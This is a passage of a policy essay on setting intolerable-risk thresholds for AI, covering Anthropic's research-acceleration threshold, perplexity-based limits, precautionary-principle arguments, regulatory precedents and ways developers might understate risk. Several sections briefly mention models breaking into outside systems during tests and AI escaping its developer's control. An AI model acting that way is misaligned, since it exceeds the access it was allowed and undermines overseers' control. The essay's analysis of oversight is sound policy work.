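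Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses about ten times, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. This rough estimate suggests that an "early warning" set at double the progress would come late, after AI has already made the researchers many times more productive.

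Five days later, the company changed its answer. In an amended share-sale filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows a forecast to trigger the threshold. This is sensible for a warning, but it makes the verdict depend on the forecasters' judgement, which the threshold was supposed to make less important.

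### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of threshold, based on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

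Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that a developer promises not to go below. Another common measure, "loss", is the logarithm of perplexity.

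*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki in which each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is attractive for this purpose because developers already track it, a single scale covers weak and strong models, and a model cannot get a perfect score as it can on a fixed set of questions. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

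Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. First, loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, developers could easily game the measure, for instance by leaving out of the training data the kind of text others will use to measure the model, which would make it look further from the limit than it is. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

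Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace. An ability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would take about 23 (16 to 34 given the interval). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially if a limit led companies to concentrate on the other methods, which could make progress faster than estimated.

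Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. That seems right for slowing the pace of AI development, where even an imperfect limit gives people time to improve safeguards. Perplexity is much less useful for checking compliance with a risk limit. The biological threshold in the table at least started from a harm and worked towards a score, whereas a perplexity limit isn't tied to any harm. A model with a perplexity just above the limit could be more dangerous than one just below it if its developer had trained it longer to act on its own or sold it with weaker filters. To equate a particular perplexity with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, someone would have to estimate the effects of such differences too.

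## Whether uncertainty is itself a reason to call a risk intolerable

An official may do all this work and still not have a defensible probability. In an earlier example, the assessors agreed only that a system's yearly risk lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Some people think such ignorance is itself a reason to call the risk intolerable, but they hold different versions of this view. Under the strongest version, any risk that nobody can quantify is intolerable and is refused automatically. Under a more moderate version, a risk counts as intolerable until the developer shows that it is within the limit. The mildest version calls only for extra caution, such as tighter safeguards or a smaller release.

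The table applies each position to two systems under the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. For both systems, the assessors agree on the range but not on the probabilities within it.

| Position | Range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 50,000 | Range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Refuse | Refuse |
| Burden on the developer | Approve | Refuse until the developer has better evidence |
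| Extra caution | Approve | Approve with stricter conditions, or refuse if no conditions would be enough |

Automatically refusing the system with the lower range would be strange. Every estimate of its risk is at most a fifth of the limit, so it complies whichever estimate is right. The official would be refusing it only because the assessors disagreed about how far below the limit it was. The serious dispute is about the other system.

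Most of the arguments come from the debate over the precautionary principle, which roughly means "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but does not require anyone to act. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

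### Arguments for precaution

Rules that look only at the worst case make poor general advice, because they can tell people to give up a likely large gain to avoid an unlikely small loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in the 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle* that such a rule is nevertheless reasonable under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

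1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

The AI system with the wide range clearly meets the first of Gardiner's conditions, but people disagree about the second. Someone who is content with today's technology may care little about what more powerful AI could add, while someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal. The third condition fits awkwardly with a numeric limit. A legislature that allows a probability of 1 in 10,000 has accepted that the disaster might happen, whereas Gardiner's rule requires avoiding an unacceptable outcome at any realistic probability. The conditions therefore suit human extinction better than an event that kills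 1,000 people.

Another argument concerns irreversible harm. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) borrows the mathematics of gambler's ruin. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, so even a tiny chance of ruin becomes a near-certainty if the gambler takes it often enough. If humanity accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, the total risk would be about 1% over a century, 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand, even though each year's risk might look reasonable on its own. Taleb and colleagues would therefore forbid any action suspected of risking ruin unless its proposers could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

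Their principle covers only harm that is both widespread and irreversible. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident is limited, and they would presumably treat an AI accident that killed 1,000 people the same way. They would see no use in a numeric limit for an AI that could end humanity, because they treat extinction as an infinite loss, which makes the expected loss infinite at any probability above zero. They apply this reasoning whether or not the probability is known, so their argument is more about the kind of harm than about uncertainty.

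The argument has two weak points. First, ruin becomes nearly certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If it started at 1 in 10,000 a year and halved every year as people learned, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. Second, treating ruin as an infinite loss makes options impossible to compare, since refusing AI also carries some tiny chance of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because trillions of small natural variations have occurred without ending life on Earth. This reply does not extend to advanced AI or engineered pandemics, which have no such record.

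People who distrust a model should be more careful, because greater uncertainty raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. In the earlier lognormal example, raising the error factor from 10 to 100 raised the chance of breaking the limit from 5% to 21%. This is a good reason for caution, but a regulator who compares the mean with the limit has already allowed for it.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an infinite result by a different route in a 2009 article, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that might turn out terribly. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. Under a common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level, and 10,000 times as much if it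 has fallen to a hundredth.

The answer then depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the losses get worse. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probabilities eventually shrink faster than the value of an extra unit grows, so the average value is finite. But people must estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that gives the curve a fat tail, which makes extreme losses much more likely. Suppose the chance of consumption falling by *k* factors of ten is proportional to 1/*k*³. Multiplying by the value of an extra unit gives 100 for one factor of ten, 1,250 for two and about 37,000 for three, and the terms keep growing, so the average is infinite.

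This result, known as the dismal theorem, needs three assumptions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, consumption must be able to fall that far, and the evidence must never rule out a very wide spread of outcomes. Weitzman acknowledged that capping the loss makes the answer finite, but showed that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that without a cap people should pay almost any price to remove the smallest chance of a killer asteroid.

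If officials count only the deaths of people now alive, the loss from AI cannot exceed about 8 billion deaths. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, an appalling but finite number that officials can compare with the benefits. Weitzman's more modest lesson still applies, which is that the expected loss may depend mostly on the shape of the distribution's tail, and the data cannot settle that shape.

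People may focus on bad scenarios because they dislike unknown probabilities, or because they think worse scenarios deserve more weight even when the probabilities are exact. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the second attitude supports the precautionary principle better. If so, a regulator should be as strict about a well-measured risk of mass death as about a poorly measured one with the same mean estimate.

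### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in the 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. Regulators can miss the contradiction if they consider only some risks, such as those that are new or easy to picture. A rule against anything that might kill 1,000 people would have the same problem with AI, because a system might help a terrorist but refusing it might delay a vaccine.

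Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be proportional, which involves two tests. The consistency test rules out a precaution if the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it would also forbid it. The efficiency test then favors the consistent precaution with the fewest harmful side effects.

The rule against anything that might kill 1,000 people fails the consistency test in the vaccine case. Steel would fix this by changing the evidence or the severity of harm that the rule requires. Suppose the official instead forbids any option if scientists can describe a plausible way it could kill a tenth of humanity. Releasing an AI that might escape its developer's control could meet that condition, while refusing to release it probably would not, so the rule would forbid release and allow refusal. If releasing the system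 only to vetted laboratories removed the danger as well as refusal did, the efficiency test would favour the limited release.

Sunstein's own position is close to this. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators also consider the cost of the precautions.

Martin Peterson's logical objection is a 2006 proof that always preferring the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome conflicts with some ordinary principles of choice. One of them is that a large enough improvement elsewhere can make up for a slightly higher chance of the fatal outcome. Defenders of the rule answered that the proof does not apply when probabilities are deeply uncertain or when people cannot weigh the outcomes against each other. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends the proof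 to both cases. A numeric limit avoids the problem because it does not rank systems by risk. Every system below the limit passes, and people can choose among them for their benefits.

### Remote and invented harms

If the mere possibility of a disaster justified a ban, anyone could get anything banned by imagining a way it might cause one. Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that someone can always imagine the precaution itself leading to catastrophe. Philosophers usually reply that a harm must meet a minimum standard of plausibility before it counts. Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes", and Carter and Peterson speak of a "de minimis requirement", from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

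A de minimis test, if it means ignoring harms below a certain probability, needs a probability estimate, which is what deep uncertainty leaves us without. David Resnik's test, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, avoids this problem by asking whether there are scientific arguments for the threat. Relevant considerations include whether the hypothesis fits with other knowledge, whether it explains anything, and whether similar things have happened before. A threat can pass this test and still be extremely unlikely.

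Some AI threats pass the test more easily than others. People have already tried to use biological weapons, so an AI that makes such an attack easier adds to a known danger. An AI that kills people on its own initiative has no precedent. Models have broken into outside systems while being tested, which makes part of that scenario more plausible, but not the step from a break-in to mass deaths. An official can use the test to decide which scenarios to take seriously, but not to determine whether their combined risk is above or below 1 in 10,000.

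### The cost of a wrong refusal

Precaution can also lead to deaths. Scientists developed golden rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies a precursor of vitamin A, to prevent blindness and death among poor children. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays in approving the crop. A Philippine court revoked its permit in 2024, citing the precautionary principle.

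Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the plants can spread beyond control. They point out that traditional food fortification can supply vitamin A without that risk, and they say that appeals to hunger are used to get people to accept Russian roulette. But a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the genetically modified foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. This finding does not rule out a rare ecological disaster, but the case for prohibition then rests mainly on that possibility, while children's deaths from vitamin A deficiency are well documented.

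The same trade-off arises with AI, though a delay does less harm than a permanent ban. If a system would save 5,000 lives a year and a study would take six months, waiting for the study would mean about 2,500 more deaths. If a rule puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't set a deadline or say what evidence is sufficient, the delay could last indefinitely.

### A regulator that adjusts its caution

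Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out a detailed policy for this situation in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under the policy, officials invoke the precautionary principle when the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment and they have good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. Good reason can be a similarity to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical account of how the harm could happen.

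HSE does not then refuse the activity automatically. Its officials construct credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one depending on how uncertain they are, and set controls as if the scenario were true. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, they may assume that it does. The controls become stricter as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. HSE considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risks. It also warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, although it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence.

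Bans have been rare. In 2001 HSE's examples included 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose risk was well known but which employers could not reliably keep away from workers. HSE also said that it would never license a reactor of the Chernobyl type, because the nuclear reaction could speed up if the cooling water boiled. Officials did not need a probability of meltdown to reject that design, and they could similarly reject an AI system whose developer had no way to shut it down.

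HSE also uses numeric limits. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the running example. HSE describes its figures as guidelines that rarely decide a case. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

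By contrast, under other UK government guidance, departments should consider how a precaution would affect innovation, investment and competition before they invoke the precautionary principle. Together, the two documents treat uncertainty as one consideration among several. This makes the policy flexible, but a developer cannot predict from it whether an AI system with the wide range would pass.

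### Two burdens of proof in American law

American law has put the burden of proof on different sides in different fields. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 lets the Environmental Protection Agency allow a pesticide residue on food only if there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", so scientific uncertainty counts against allowing the residue.

The dispute over chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that some studies have linked to harm to children's brains, tested this rule. The agency refused to ban residues on the grounds that the science was unresolved. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the agency could not leave the permitted levels in place without finding them safe, and ordered it to change or revoke them. The agency revoked them all. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023 because the agency had not properly considered keeping a few uses that its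 own scientists thought might be safe. So even a strict burden of proof left room for approving some uses.

In 1980 the US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the regulator in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm at much higher levels but little at 10, and it assumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk. He suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a 1 in 1,000 chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

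Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. Workers went without the limit's protection during the delay, though the final rule had better evidence behind it.

Under the pesticide standard, an official would refuse the AI system with the wide range. Under the benzene standard, the official would have to show that the system was more likely than not to break the limit. As an earlier section showed, the probability of breaking it is 99% if every value in the range is equally likely and 50% if every tenfold band is equally likely, so whether the official could meet the benzene standard depends on which assumption is used.

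Approving a new AI model seems closer to approving a pesticide than to restricting an existing industry. The benzene standard also suits harms that build up among identifiable workers, where researchers can count cases and regulators can correct a mistake, which they could not do after an AI catastrophe.

### Flu research and a gap of three million times

Some laboratories alter flu viruses to learn how they might come to spread among people, and critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated this risk. They started from the rate of accidental infections recorded in American high-containment laboratories, about 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would start a pandemic. This gave a pandemic risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000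 per laboratory per year, and they thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments in Rotterdam, replied in 2015 that these averages did not describe a laboratory with extra precautions such as vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine. He lowered the risk by a factor for each precaution and arrived at less than one such accident in 33 billion years, a rate at least 3 million times lower than the other estimate.

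The running example's limit happens to equal the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. An official who believed Fouchier's figure would pass the laboratory easily, while one who believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure would put the risk at ten times the limit. The official can narrow the dispute by taking a mean of the two estimates, weighted by how credible each one is. Fouchier's figure is practically zero, so the mean depends almost entirely on how much weight the other estimate deserves. If the other estimate is Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, the laboratory fails when that weight is above 10%.

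Fouchier's calculation is vulnerable to the problem that Ord's team described, because it assumes that every precaution works as claimed. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is unsound, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applies in that case, the overall risk is 1 in a million. That is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure, but still well within the limit. Averages from other laboratories may also overstate the risk of an unusually careful one, so neither side's figure is conclusive.

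In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that researchers expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. The government commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The study mostly compared the risks of different experiments with one another because the data were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities reliably.

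The pause ended in December 2017, although nobody had resolved the disagreement. Under the replacement policy, a government panel reviewed each risky proposal before funding and considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. The policy set no maximum probability. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding again for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

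The pause allowed time for a review process but did not produce an agreed estimate of the probability. If it had been set to last until experts agreed, it might never have ended.

### Proposals to prohibit AI

In October 2025 the same question arose for AI as a whole. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the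 statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

The statement puts a demanding burden of proof on developers. The concerned and sceptical forecasters hardly moved towards each other after long discussion, so a consensus may not come for many years, and a ban that waits for one could work much like automatic refusal. Its supporters can reply that this is appropriate for a technology that might kill everyone. They have a reasonable case by Steel's consistency test, because superintelligence could plausibly cause extinction and waiting for it probably could not. People would also keep the benefits of existing AI, which the statement leaves alone. But the statement does not specify how much risk is compatible with "safely", so scientists could agree that the risk was 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether the condition was met.

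Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines as precedents for absolute prohibitions, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. But these treaties ban things whose purpose is to kill, and governments knew what the weapons did. The treaties therefore support banning something because of the harm it does more than banning it because its risks are uncertain.

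In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, take a position between a ban and ordinary regulation. They want developers to prove safety before release and governments to set "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They accept that the risk might be tolerable if a model could teach a novice about weapons but the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Since nobody has reliable estimates of that chance, they would set the threshold as if the knowledge were dangerous. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability, because developers cannot withdraw such models after release.

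They do not treat every sign of danger as intolerable. A sensitive test may detect even a small increase in risk, so punishing companies for any detectable increase would discourage them from running such tests. If a test's confidence interval overlaps the threshold, they call for a larger study instead of an immediate ban.

They come closest to automatic refusal when they advise that regulators could bar AI from fields such as healthcare or lending where the risk estimates are highly uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level. This is easier to defend than a general ban because the rest of the economy could still use the system, although patients would lose any benefit from it. A later article, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), adds that plans for a model approaching an intolerable threshold must include refusing to release it.

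Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they rest mostly on personal judgement rather than past cases or an accepted theory. They also argued that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They instead favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against attacks that people could carry out without AI.

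The argument that risk estimates are unreliable is strong against anyone who wants a ban because the risk is, say, 10%. It is weaker against someone who puts the burden of proof on developers, because their case does not depend on that number. The argument about freedom applies to developers as well as to those who want a ban. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and reasonable people can reject its belief that the system is safe enough.

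## Who makes the estimate, and rules against understating it

The company that builds an AI system usually also estimates its risk, and a numeric limit gives it a reason to estimate low. If anything above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, everyone working on the estimate can see which answers would keep the product off the market. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main arguments against risk limits for AI. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it leaves the company tempted to understate the risk instead. The company can do this without lying, because it has to choose the scenarios, the experts and the rule for pooling their estimates, and it can pick defensible options that happen to give a low figure, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

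The wider the uncertainty, the more a developer can gain by choosing its estimation method. Suppose a system's true risk is ten times the limit, and the developer can choose among five reasonable methods. Each method's estimates are lognormally distributed around the true risk, and the methods' errors are independent.

| Error factor of each method | Chance of passing with one method fixed in advance | Chance of passing with the lowest of five |
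|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 | 5% | 23% |
| 100 | 21% | 68% |

METR's estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold is 2 times, so anyone free to choose the analysis after seeing the results could have put the company on either side of it.

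The EU's Code of Practice removes some of this freedom. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must define their criteria beforehand, so they can't loosen the criteria when a release is due. However, developers still make the estimate they compare with these criteria, and the public can seldom check it. They have to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only if a model might pose more risk than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce that risk.

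Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much an AI helps with the idea, another with acquiring the agent, and others with growing, formulating and releasing it. Someone who sees only one step can't easily tell what answer would make the system pass. But if all five estimates are 30% too low, their product is about a sixth of what it should be. The company also still chooses the assessors.

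### Prescribing the assumptions

A regulator can stop companies from choosing favorable assumptions by writing cautious ones into the rules. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a year later, did this for the calculation of how hot reactor fuel gets after a pipe breaks. Plant owners had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. They also had to assume that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figures implied, and that the most damaging single failure had disabled part of the emergency cooling equipment.

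The drawback was that the calculations no longer described what would probably happen. Later experiments showed that the calculations generally overstated the temperature, which meant they restricted how owners ran their reactors for little gain in safety. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which began with a small leak through a stuck valve, also criticised regulators for concentrating on large pipe breaks.

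In 1988 the NRC began accepting realistic estimates with their uncertainty stated, as in the method of 59 simulation runs. Owners who chose this option had to compare their models with experiments. Any owner who finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit must report it within 30 days. Since 2000, owners who can measure their reactor's power more accurately have also been allowed to assume less than the extra 2%, and many have used this to raise output slightly. Owners who don't want to do the extra work can still use the cautious figures.

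An AI regulator could prescribe how often attackers try and how often they get past a model's filters. In the invented biological example, changing one attempt every five years to one a year raised the risk from half the limit to two and a half times the limit, so whoever chooses that figure largely decides whether the model is judged to be within the limit. Reactor engineers could add 20% to the heat they had measured from spent fuel, but nobody has a comparable measurement of AI-assisted attacks, so a regulator couldn't show that its prescribed figure was cautious. The error-reporting rule would be easier to copy. For example, a regulator could give developers 30 days to report any discovery that changes a risk estimate by more than a factor of two.

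### Charging banks for their misses

Banks, like AI companies, face a temptation to understate their risks. Since 1996 the Basel Committee has let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, so a lower forecast means less capital. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the 1996 rules, it had to hold roughly three times its average forecast of losses over a ten-day period. Supervisors then counted how many of the last 250 trading days had losses larger than forecast, and raised the multiplier if there were five or more.

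The Committee's current standard, which several countries have been slow to adopt, bases capital on expected shortfall and starts from a multiplier of 1.5. It still counts misses against the 99% forecast, and a trading desk with more than 12 in a year loses the right to use the bank's own model.

| Misses in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current standard | Chance for an honest bank |
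|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.025% |

The last column assumes that the bank's forecasts are exactly right and that its misses are independent. The chance of *k* misses is then

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

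where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the rows from five misses upwards gives 10.8%, so an honest bank is penalised by chance about one time in nine. Bad days tend to come together, which makes the real figure higher. The cost is small, because the average penalty under the 1996 rules adds only 0.05 to a multiplier of 3.

The penalty depends on the size of the apparent error. Five misses in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If losses follow a bell curve, forecasts would have to be 13% higher to bring that down to 1%, and 13% of 3 is about 0.4. A bank whose forecasts are 19% too low will miss on 3% of days and face a penalty 87% of the time. The test reduces the capital it saves from 19% to about 4% on average.

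Banks can also respond by forecasting losses that are too high. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang reported in a 2008 article that losses at Canada's six largest banks exceeded the banks' forecasts twice in 7,354 trading days, when about 74 misses were expected. For a catastrophe limit, it would be better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

### Scoring what can be observed

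The Basel test works because even an honest bank has two or three misses a year. If AI systems ran exactly at a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, it would take 25,000 system-years to expect that many catastrophes. If ten developers each ran a system at ten times the limit for ten years, there would be a 90% chance that no catastrophe happened and all ten looked honest. If one did happen, the penalty would come after the deaths, and the company might not survive to pay it.

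Nuclear regulators partly solve this problem by studying near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has examined faults at operating reactors and estimated how likely each was to lead to core damage, given what had already failed. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Regulators can add up such chances and divide by the years of operation to estimate risk without waiting for a meltdown.

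Koessler and colleagues want AI companies and regulators to collect data on near misses too. An obvious example is a model breaking into an outside system during a test. Counting these break-ins can refute part of a safety argument. If a developer assumes they happen at most once a year on average, the chance of seeing four or more in a year is less than 2%. But the count can't be used to estimate the chance that a break-in leads to 1,000 deaths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate the chance that a near miss at a reactor leads to a serious accident because it knows which pumps and valves still worked.

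Penalties for near misses would also encourage companies to hide them. To encourage disclosure in aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise reserve its penalties for incidents that a company failed to report.

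Predictions about intermediate quantities are easier to score. Before each release, a regulator could ask a developer to give 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as test scores or the time outsiders take to get past a filter. If five or more misses triggered a penalty, an honest, well-calibrated developer would be penalized by chance about 4% of the time, while one whose ranges missed 40% of the time would be penalized 95% of the time. These percentages assume that the misses are independent, but one surprise about a model's general ability could cause several at once. The penalty could be to widen the developer's risk range to correct for past errors.

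The regulator would have to choose the questions, or developers would pick easy ones. It would also have to discourage uselessly wide ranges. Statisticians do this with the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If a test result is 63, a range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 20 × 3 = 80, and a range of 30 to 70 scores 40. A developer gets its best expected score by stating the range it really believes. Good scores would show that a developer is honest and competent about measurable things, but they would not test its estimate of the last step, from a dangerous ability to mass deaths.

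### Reviewers from outside

When nobody can check the final estimate against outcomes, someone other than the developer has to examine the reasoning behind it. Koessler and colleagues think that checking compliance with a risk limit may require regulators to make their own estimates. The NRC keeps its own risk models of American reactors for this purpose. No AI regulator has comparable models, and private organisations do most outside review of AI risk estimates, on terms they negotiate with the developer.

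METR's terms with Anthropic changed quickly in 2026. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to test the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's misalignment argument, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

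The November assessment of research speed was much more thorough. METR spent 11 weeks on it, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, though Lorica notes that its access had limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster.

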